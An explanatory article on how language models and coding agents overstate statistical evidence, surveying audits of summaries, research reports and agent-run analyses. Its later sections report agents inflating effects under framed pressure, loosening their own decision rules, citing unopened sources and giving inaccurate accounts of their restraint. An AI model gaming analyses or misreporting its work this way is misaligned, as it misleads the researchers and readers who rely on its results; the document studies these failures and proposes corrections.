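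A model can recognise a misinterpretation and still make one itself. GPT-4 appears in both sets of experiments, though the versions may differ. With a good prompt, it rejected 25 of 26 false statements, but on the prediction question ChatGPT 4 went from 100 correct answers to 1 when p rose from 0.049 to 0.051. As noted earlier, models also did worse at applying facts about drug users' health than at stating them. A developer who checks only whether a model can define a p-value will learn little about how it interprets trial results.

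### Newer models and free writing

The models in the 2025 experiment are about two years old or more, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of it on current ones. McShane and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not reliably better, and o3-mini, the newest they tested, was among the worst. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane speculates that stronger models may imitate human answers more closely, including the mistakes. The results only weakly support a trend. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model tested, beat the larger ones, but ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, the smallest and oldest OpenAI model tested, did worse than OpenAI's others on most questions. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to how a late-2026 model would perform.

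*When Stability Fails* (2026), the closest newer experiment, gave several models a fixed table of gene activity results and asked them to select genes, varying the statistical threshold and the wording of the request. The models often selected the same genes on every run, but their selections agreed poorly with those of a standard statistical procedure. Small changes in wording altered which genes they chose, looser thresholds led them to choose too many, and they sometimes named genes that weren't in the table.

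That result is a reason for caution about the 100 repetitions in the 2025 experiment, which, as with benchmarks, reduce only the uncertainty from variation between runs. The three questions describe just two invented studies, and the effect of adding one phrase to the survival question shows how much the answers can depend on wording. The experiment shows that these models could judge results dichotomously, but not how often they would do so across the thousands of ways real papers report results.

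In the scored trials, the models also had to answer with a single letter. In free text, a model could report that drug A did better, that the evidence is moderate, and that the true gap is probably less than 8 points. A gap nearer 5 points would be a reasonable guess, since Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that half of trials with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 overstate the effect by at least 56%. A letter can't express any of this, and the answer form in the magnesium and depression task likewise had no room for GLM 5.3's careful reading.

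Answering with a letter can also hide overstatement. At p = 0.049, a model that would have written "drug A is proven to work" gets full marks, and so does one that would have written "drug A is probably somewhat better". None of the questions asks whether an extra 0.7 months of life, or eight more recoveries per hundred patients, would be worth having.

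## Comparing what models write with the studies they summarise

Most people who use a language model to read research ask it for prose rather than a multiple-choice answer. To check that prose for overstatement, researchers compare it with the study or document it is based on. Four such audits cover abstracts of cancer trials, summaries of scientific papers, long research reports and answers to clinical questions. Their rates of overstatement range from about 6% of claims to more than 90%, partly because they measure different things.

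### Spin in cancer trials

*Spin* is reporting that makes a trial's result look more favourable than its data show. It is common in medicine. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of a sample of abstracts whose main result was not statistically significant.

A test of whether spin misleads models used 30 pairs of abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had prepared for a 2014 experiment on cancer researchers and clinicians. Each pair described one trial with a non-significant main result, once with spin and once without, at nearly the same length. Boutron's team had replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers could not rely on what they already knew about the drugs.

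Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The gap for the human experts in 2014 was 0.71 points, and all 22 models had a larger one.

Many of the models could recognise spin when asked to look for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, and the average across models was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet spin shifted the ratings of even the models that were right more than 80% of the time by more than it shifted the experts' ratings. A model that could spot an error could still make it, as with misinterpretations of p-values.

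The average gap fell most, to 1.14 points, when a single prompt told the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment. Giving the models the correct label reduced the gap to 1.94, and giving each model its own earlier verdict reduced it to 2.59. Yun and colleagues then tried 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with GPT-4o writing the versions without spin. The gap started at 1.99 and fell to 1.05 with the correct label. The models' own verdicts made no difference, and the combined prompt helped less than it had with the cancer trials.

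Some gap between the ratings is probably justified, because the paired abstracts differ in content as well as tone. For example, one trial tested an addition to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. The spun abstract reports a higher detection rate among women with mildly abnormal results (14.4% against 11.4%, p = 0.035 on a one-sided test). The rewritten abstract omits this and reports the rates for all women (21.8% against 19.9%, p = 0.143). GPT-4o Mini rated the spun abstract 7 and the rewritten one 3. Sensible readers who each saw only one of the abstracts might also have rated the spun one a little higher.

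The rewritten abstracts also make the opposite mistake. In a breast cancer trial, the disease progressed 8% more slowly on treatment A than on its comparator, with a 95% interval from 26% more slowly to 14% faster. The spun abstract concludes that A was "at least as effective", and the rewritten one that it "was not more effective". The interval establishes neither. The result is like drug B's, and a model that accepted the rewritten conclusion would dismiss a possibly important effect. Yun and colleagues measured only the gap between the two ratings, so a model could score perfectly even if both ratings were too low.

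They also had the 22 models summarise each abstract in language a ten-year-old could follow. Three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone, and the gap between spun and unspun versions was 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points, depending on the rater. So the summaries passed on the spin, at least as judged by these models. It is unclear whether the summaries made the spin worse, and no lay readers took part.

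### Broader wording in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked at how widely a summary applies a study's result. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models: 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. Two coders then marked each original and each summary as "generalised" if it stated a result in any of three ways:

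- as a *generic*, a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- in the present tense, when the past tense would have confined it to the people studied
- as a recommendation to act.

For example, one abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, without changing their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised this as dulaglutide being "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks.

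The table shows the percentage of summaries with a generalised conclusion, for the same 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
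| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the excess over the 20% of cases in which the abstracts themselves overgeneralised. The lowest figure is for DeepSeek with the plain request, and the highest is for LLaMA with the stricter one.

The stricter request told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, but every model in the table that received it, except Claude, produced generalised summaries more often. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the request may have worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they present this as untested. Another possibility is that the request produced longer summaries, which had more chances to be counted as generalised because a single broad sentence was enough.

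Experts had already summarised the same 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the researchers could compare the models' summaries with theirs. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

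The paper's abstract describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely". This is an overstatement, because an odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of two percentages when the outcome is common. LLaMA 3.3 70B has an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, but the table shows a rise from 20% to 89%, which is about four and a half times as high. With an odds ratio of 4.85, a rate of 40% would rise to 76%, which is less than double.

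Peters and Chin-Yee also treat two nearly identical results as different. They count ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralise, at 41% (p = 0.047), but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 40% (p = 0.064), and they recommend Claude for summarising science. Neither p-value is below the 0.025 threshold that their methods section sets for this comparison. Their recommendation is better supported for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

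### How people and models read generics

Broader wording does harm only if readers interpret it more broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion came in three forms: a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version, and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was on five-point scales.

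The table shows how far ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's, in points.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes a generic statement may therefore mean something narrower than the public will understand, and a model may interpret it more broadly still. But there are no correct answers to check the ratings against. Much evidence beyond any one study supports the claim about statins, and a model that has learned from that evidence should rate the claim as credible. Each model's 50 responses also came from repeated runs of one system, so they aren't equivalent to responses from 50 independent readers.

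The same participants chose the best wording for a result that was statistically significant with a medium-sized effect. Among the people, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often explaining that it was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the people. None of the four wordings mentioned that the effect was medium-sized.

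Verb tense may matter less than Peters and Chin-Yee's coding assumes. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, found that readers rated generic headlines as slightly more generalisable than headlines with the word "some", but no different from past-tense headlines. Peters and colleagues did find a 0.36-point difference between generics and the past tense, but their sample included experts, and the psychologists reacted to tense much more strongly than laypeople did. A summary that only changes "reduced" to "reduces" may mislead few laypeople.

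### Research reports with many sources

Those summaries came from models that are now old, and each covered a single paper. Current systems search the web and write long reports from dozens of documents. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett tested seven of these systems in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, published in October 2026. They call a conclusion *smoothed* if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

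Their method, SmoothScore, uses OpenAI models throughout. GPT-5-mini first picks out a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps any hedges attached to them. It then searches every document the report cites twice for each conclusion. The first search looks for supporting evidence. The second is sceptical and looks for contrary results, limits and conditions, and successes of rival approaches. GPT-5-mini sorts everything it finds by topic, so that evidence for and against the same point sits together. GPT-5 reads the result and scores the conclusion by the smallest repair that would make it faithful:

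1. None needed.
2. Add a caveat.
3. Revise a material part, such as the scope or the level of confidence.
4. Recast the conclusion as much narrower or mixed.
5. Replace it.

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as a material overstatement and 4 or more as severe. They used 125 questions from four benchmarks, and the table gives the range across those benchmarks.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
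|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% |

In one of its worst conclusions, the system wrote that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that differ between institutions while "strictly preserving" privacy. The cited documents showed that the method helps, but that performance still falls as the data differ more and that attacks on privacy remain possible. In other conclusions, the system combined techniques that researchers had tested only separately and claimed the benefits of all of them. It tended to make stronger claims when asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps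 because the question led it to pick one and defend it.

The systems often cited pages they had not opened. On the largest benchmark, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on material such as search snippets, which seldom contain a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had the two models write their reports again with the full documents, with instructions to match claims to the evidence, or with both.

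| Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked here, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's instruction to avoid inaccuracies did not. This could be because the models are newer, or because telling a model to match its claims to the evidence gives it more to act on than telling it to avoid mistakes.

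### Claims with quotes from clinical guidelines

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much lower rate of overstatement. Fourteen models answered 222 clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quote that supported it. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether the quotes supported the whole claim and, if not, what had gone wrong.

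Of the 7,049 claims that came with a genuine quote, the judge found that 45% went beyond it. The shortfalls, added up across the fourteen models, were:

| Shortfall | Claims | Share of quoted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Detail that the quote does not contain | 2,725 | 38.7% |
| Inflated strength ("should" becomes "must") | 293 | 4.2% |
| Inflated scope (diabetic patients become all patients) | 115 | 1.6% |
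| Association presented as a cause | 12 | 0.2% |

When the models added details, they had usually failed to quote the supporting text rather than exaggerated. For instance, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the passage it quoted didn't mention when to start. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that the models had read, they found support for most such claims, and the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%.

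The other three kinds are closer to what a statistician would call overstatement, and together they affected 6% of quoted claims. The rate ranged from about 2% for GPT-5.4 mini to 11% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures may be too low because each claim went into only one category, so a claim that both added a detail and inflated a recommendation might count only as an addition.

Several differences explain why 6% is so far below SmoothScore's figures. Guideline writers have already weighed the evidence, so a model can often repeat their recommendation almost unchanged. Guidelines also contain fewer bare associations than epidemiological papers do, so there are fewer for a model to mistake for causes. Most importantly, the judge saw only the quotes that the model had chosen, so a claim could pass even if the model left out a limitation that appeared two paragraphs later. SmoothScore's sceptical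 search is designed to find such omissions.

### How reliable the model judges are

In Peters and Chin-Yee's audit, people coded the texts. A third researcher, who did not know where each text came from, recoded 100 of them, and agreement was good (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The other three audits used models to judge at least some of the text.

In the clinical study, DeepSeek seems to have judged reliably whether a short quote supports a sentence, which is a fairly narrow question. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and they agreed with DeepSeek (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as with each other (0.85).

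Judging a conclusion against dozens of documents is harder. Two of SmoothScore's developers scored 73 conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time. GPT-5 matched the first developer 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time. But the first developer gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, so many of the "material" overstatements are open to dispute.

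GPT-5's scores also put the systems further apart than the developer's did. The 73 conclusions came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini. The developer's average scores were 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini, while GPT-5's were 1.71 and 3.04. Singha Roy and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an alternative judge. Its scores matched the developer's only 19% of the time, and its average for Luna was 2.88, close to GPT-5's average for Gemini. The percentages in the SmoothScore table would therefore look very different with another judge.

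The ranking of the systems is more reliable. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all placed Luna first and Gemini last, as the developer did, so GPT-5's ranking was not simply the result of bias towards another OpenAI model. But that check left out both Claude systems, so the gap between them and Luna and Sol is based on GPT-5's judgements alone.

Yun and colleagues' plain-language summaries present the most serious difficulty. The gap between spun and unspun versions depended much more on which model rated the summaries than on which model wrote them, and all three raters were susceptible to spin. A rater that overreacts to slight optimism would report a large gap even if a parent reading the summary would hardly notice the optimism.

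### When a summary leaves out the size of an effect

None of the four audits measures whether a summary accurately conveys the size of an effect. Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope. Yun and colleagues asked how likely a benefit was, but a tiny benefit can be very likely. Zhang and colleagues counted inflated recommendations, populations and causal claims. SmoothScore covers scope and certainty, and considers magnitude only when a conclusion includes one. Its judge is instructed not to penalise a conclusion for omitting findings, so "drug A lowers blood pressure" would probably get the best possible score.

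Yet leaving out an effect size can by itself mislead readers. Michal and Shah (2024), in *A Practical Significance Bias in Laypeople's Evaluation of Scientific Findings*, ran two online experiments with 800 US adults in total. In the first, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Discerning Discoveries* describes, participants read about an expensive new mathematics curriculum. Some read that it had raised the share of proficient pupils by 10%, some that the increase was 2%, and some only that pupils had improved. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the curriculum.

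People given no figure were more likely to recommend the curriculum than those given a figure of 2%, and as likely as those given 10%. Only one in ten of them remarked that the figure was missing. The second experiment, about an energy bar that cost twice as much as its rivals, gave similar results. With about 100 people each, the groups may have been too small to reveal a modest difference between "no figure" and "large effect", but readers clearly did not assume that an unstated effect was small.

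Stating the size of an effect helped most, but not all, people. Participants who were less comfortable with numbers were more likely to endorse the small effects, even when Michal and Shah first asked them to consider whether the effect was meaningful. Michal suggested that journalists could make small numbers more concrete or explain what they mean in context, according to the University of Michigan's *News reports that don't report magnitude of scientific findings could mislead* (2024).

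*How to reduce practical significance bias in science communication with pre-service teachers?*, a conference paper, shows how inaccurate such assumptions can be. Trainee teachers read about a difference of 0.2 standard deviations without being told its size, and their average estimates ranged from 0.91 to 1.42. In the blood-pressure example, that would be like assuming that a drug lowers pressure by 14 to 21 mmHg when it lowers it by 3. The estimates improved to between 0.13 and 0.41 when the trainees learned how much the two groups overlapped. For a difference of 0.2, the overlap is about 92%, so nearly everyone in one group has a counterpart in the other.

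These experiments used articles and descriptions, not summaries written by models, but a reader has no reason to treat a missing number differently because a model left it out.

### How much a summary can drop

Summaries have to leave things out, and Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that Peters and Chin-Yee treat these ordinary omissions as errors. They judge summaries against the abstract, which is one of the most cautious parts of a paper. In the discussion section, researchers explain what their results might mean, often in much broader terms than a model would use. Readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation. On Grawitch's view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but not whether those departures are exaggerations or reasonable inferences.

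Grawitch is right about the last point, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they did not assess whether the broader claims were warranted. They reply that someone who asks only for a summary should get only the original's claims. The experts who wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to compress the same articles but broadened the claims less, which counts against Grawitch too. Grawitch answers that they were writing a particular kind of summary, for clinicians.

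The claim that abstracts are especially cautious is doubtful. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a language model judge the strength of papers' main results from different sections. In some fields, the model usually judged the result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion. The study used one model and one publisher's journals, and it examined how strongly papers state their results rather than how broadly they apply them. Still, if abstracts overstate results, a summary that matches its abstract could be too confident, and Peters and Chin-Yee's method would not detect this.

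A better test of an omission is whether the missing information would change the reader's decision. Most readers of the dulaglutide summary don't need the exact doses, but a doctor choosing between dulaglutide and another drug needs to know that the trial compared it only with a placebo. Anyone considering bean extract for weight loss needs to know that the average loss was too small to be useful. By this test, the effect size can rarely be left out, and it takes little space: "by 0.5 mmHg, too little to affect treatment" adds eight words to a summary of drug A. Caution about scope and certainty can also add little length. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 only the instructions, its reports grew by about a tenth.

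## Observing AI agents that analyse data themselves

Those summaries covered other people's studies, but coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also carry out studies themselves. Given data and a question, they write and run code, look at the output and decide what to report. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used such agents. An agent that does the analysis can overstate the evidence during that analysis, before it starts writing the report.

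### Choosing among defensible analyses

Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether a rise in the minimum wage changed employment, when in fact it had no effect. The agent could reasonably study either teenagers or adults. If it tests both and reports only the result with the smaller p-value, the chance of reporting a significant result rises from 5% to 9.75%, assuming the tests are independent.

A list of the tests an agent ran may not reveal multiple testing. The agent might look at a chart, notice that employment changed more among teenagers, and test only them. It could then truthfully report that it ran a single test, but its p-value would still be too small.

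Real datasets offer many more choices, and agents choose differently from one another even when nobody pushes them toward a particular answer. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test the same six hypotheses on ten years of stock-market data. Results varied substantially, partly because the agents measured the same concept in different ways.

### Requests for a significant result

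In February 2026, Asher and colleagues tested whether Claude Code and Codex would search for statistically significant results. They used four published political-science datasets in which the original researchers had found little or no effect, and varied the description of the research and the pressure to find something. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the prompt presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty, both agents worked through many statistical models and inflated the effect, especially when the study design left them more choices.

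Careful researchers also try many models to check a result, but they report all of them, while someone hunting for significance reports only the best one. An agent that objects only to the word "significant" will miss this difference.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested a similar instruction, which asked agents to try alternative defensible approaches and choose the one closest to the published result. Overall accuracy held steady for Claude Code and rose from 62% to 74% for Codex. But some results could not be reproduced because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to report that. On those tasks, accuracy fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex.

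Gunsilius and colleagues used a vaguer request. They gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 98% of the time, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Picking the most significant of 15 independent tests would give about the same rate as Claude's, and picking from 41 would give about the same rate as GPT's. The word "compelling" encourages this, as do many real requests, but an agent could have replied that it found nothing compelling.

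### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent can also change its conclusions without changing the numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied with identical data. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each with a neutral prompt, then ran them again with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

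| Agent and instruction | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs concluding that the data support it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, favour the hypothesis | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, favour the hypothesis | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Alizadeh and colleagues describe Claude Code's estimates as essentially unchanged because the confidence intervals for the two conditions overlap. The rise from 18.7% to 26.0% in the share of estimates supporting the hypothesis may still be real, but about three-quarters of the estimates did not support it, so the new verdicts came mostly from interpretation.

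They attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the other prompt, only 8 did. But verdicts also changed among the runs that had a rule, so missing rules can't be the whole explanation. None of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral prompt concluded in favour of the hypothesis, compared with at least 6 of the 8 under the other prompt. The agent had often written a rule and then not applied it. Only 2 of the 20 final reports quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10 with the neutral prompt. In three runs the agent openly loosened its standard, in one case by counting how many estimates pointed in the predicted direction, whether or not they were significant.

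A rule therefore helps only if someone checks that the conclusion follows from it. A reader who checked Claude Code's code and reran its regressions would have found nothing wrong.

Balani and Panda studied interpretation separately from the choice of analysis by giving a model finished results. They wrote four summaries of invented data, paired each one with each of four instructions, and ran each combination 30 times. Another model judged whether each conclusion was wrong.

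| Data | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Look only for weaknesses | Look for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Difference due to a confounder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Unclear result, small study | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

Most of the responses behind the 100% figure did not claim an effect, but wrongly called the result a credible null. In the blood-pressure example, this is like mistaking drug B for drug D. Only 5 of the 480 responses presented a result as more positive than the data allowed.

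The judging is questionable. The judge was supposed to mark "tone only" when the conclusion was right but the wording was slanted, yet it gave that mark to 97% of the small-study responses in the last column, all of which it had also marked as wrong. A model told to look only for weaknesses is also partly following its instructions when it doubts a real effect. The perfect record on confounding may be partly due to the summary, which included a note that the difference had failed a check.

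### Agents with opposite beliefs

Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents they were social scientists who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. Neither the average estimates nor the verdicts changed detectably. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on the same question and got opposing results.

Miao and colleagues' agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as the final result. The agents estimated how much each extra point of immigration changed support for welfare. On average, the estimates of agents with pro-immigration and anti-immigration beliefs differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for human researchers with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship,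 the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged every estimate an agent produced, which hides any preference for one of them, whereas Miao and colleagues made the agents pick one. In the study by Miao and colleagues, the gap was close to zero in the first round, widened as the agents saw results and decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose a final model. Two agents saw nearly the same negative association in a simple regression, but one took it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls.

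Reviewers rarely caught the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses across four research questions. Human experts reviewed 40 of them, and in 31 of those at least two of the three reviewers found no major error, though the experts often disagreed with one another. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

Nobody can rewind a human researcher and see what they would have done with different data. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that a coding agent can be reset, and they use this to correct its p-value. Their method has four steps:

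1. Keep the code for the analysis the agent reported, along with its p-value, p.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run that code on each. Sort them into favourable ones, where the p-value is p or lower, and the rest.
3. Reset the agent and give it subsamples from both groups with the original prompt. Record how often it chooses the same analysis again.
4. If it does so in a share a₁ of the favourable subsamples and a₀ of the others, calculate:

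corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

If the agent chooses the same analysis equally often in both groups, a₁ and a₀ cancel and the p-value does not change. In the minimum-wage example, suppose the agent reported the result for teenagers, with p = 0.03. It would choose teenagers again about 98.5% of the time when their p-value was that low, and about 48.5% of the time otherwise. The corrected p-value is 0.059, which is no longer significant.

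Agents sometimes adjust for multiple testing themselves, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem, because an agent adjusts for the tests it ran and would have run different ones on other data. In their simulations, replaying brought the false positive rate down to nearly 5%.

Agents differed on real data. Asked for the most statistically compelling result in data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis consistently. With the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's own account of its restraint is therefore poor evidence that it was restrained.

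The method still relies on the agent to report, after each run, which hypothesis and statistical model it used, and to judge whether they match the original ones. The correction also assumes that the agent behaves much the same way on smaller samples. It doesn't yet cover time series or spatial data, and it doesn't cover a researcher who reads the result, rewrites the prompt and tries again. It can also be slow, because choosing an analysis sometimes took an agent 157,000 times as long as running it.

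### The agentic bootstrap

An agent that always chose the same unusual analysis regardless of the data would pass this test. Its p-value would need no correction, but a reader would still want to know that most analysts would have reported something else.

Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Unlike a p-value, it reflects how the conclusion would vary if different analysts studied those data. To estimate it, they use the Agentic Bootstrap, in which many agents carry out plausible analyses and log them all. If 30 out of 1,000 analyses gave a result at least as extreme, m would be about 0.03.

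When they applied this to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05, and 1.8% had one below 0.01. If the researchers had drawn their analyses at random from the same pool, the figures would be about 5% and 1%.

Selective reporting could explain the excess, but so could gaps in the pool of analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues found that their agents considered a narrower range of countries than the human teams did, and that no agent's statistical model matched a human one on all 174 recorded choices. A good analysis that agents seldom produce would get a low m-value. A high m-value offers limited reassurance, because every analysis in the pool may share the same unmeasured confounder.

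### Agents that gave up on their hypotheses

Agents don't always chase positive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, a goal that gave it a reason to oversell. Both agents still rejected their initial hypotheses, abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and wrote up negative results.

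This is evidence against a general preference for significant results, but the agents' work was still not careful. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as substantive findings, which again mistakes drug B's trial for drug D's. They could have run bigger tests, since both used less than half their budget. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and carried on. The researchers who had written the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. These researchers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample, though a repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

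Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, found that two older systems made the more familiar errors of picking easier benchmarks and selecting results after the fact.

### Experiments designed to refute a finding

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want researchers to use agents mainly to try to refute claims. A program that fails its tests gets fixed or thrown away, but an agent analysing data can keep adjusting its analysis until something looks publishable, and more analysis of the same data seldom rules anything out. Fa and Culjak propose that every claim produced with an agent's help should come with the best attempt to refute it. Publishers would require code that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Researchers have long known that they should try to refute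 their claims but preferred to spend the time on their next paper, and agents greatly reduce the time needed.

The POPPER system designs series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combines their results in a way that limits false positives, but it only analyses existing databases. Fa and Culjak want agents to also design new experiments whose results would differ depending on which explanation is true. Until somebody runs such an experiment, they would treat an agent's finding as a hypothesis.

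The proposal needs a safeguard against biased critics. Balani and Panda's model cast doubt on a real effect in 97% of cases when told to look only for weaknesses. An agent searching for a null result also has as many analyses to choose from as one searching for an effect. Researchers would have to decide in advance which result would count as a refutation.

To demonstrate this, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey data on vitamin D and depression. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and the other had to find no association. Both succeeded. The table gives both results in points on a depression questionnaire for each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood.

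| Agent's goal | Difference in score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an association | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The two agents' results hardly conflict, although Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting. The first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval, and both agents found that any association is tiny on the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 27. By the first agent's estimate, even 50 extra nanomoles per litre, a large change for most people, would go with a difference of about a quarter of a point.

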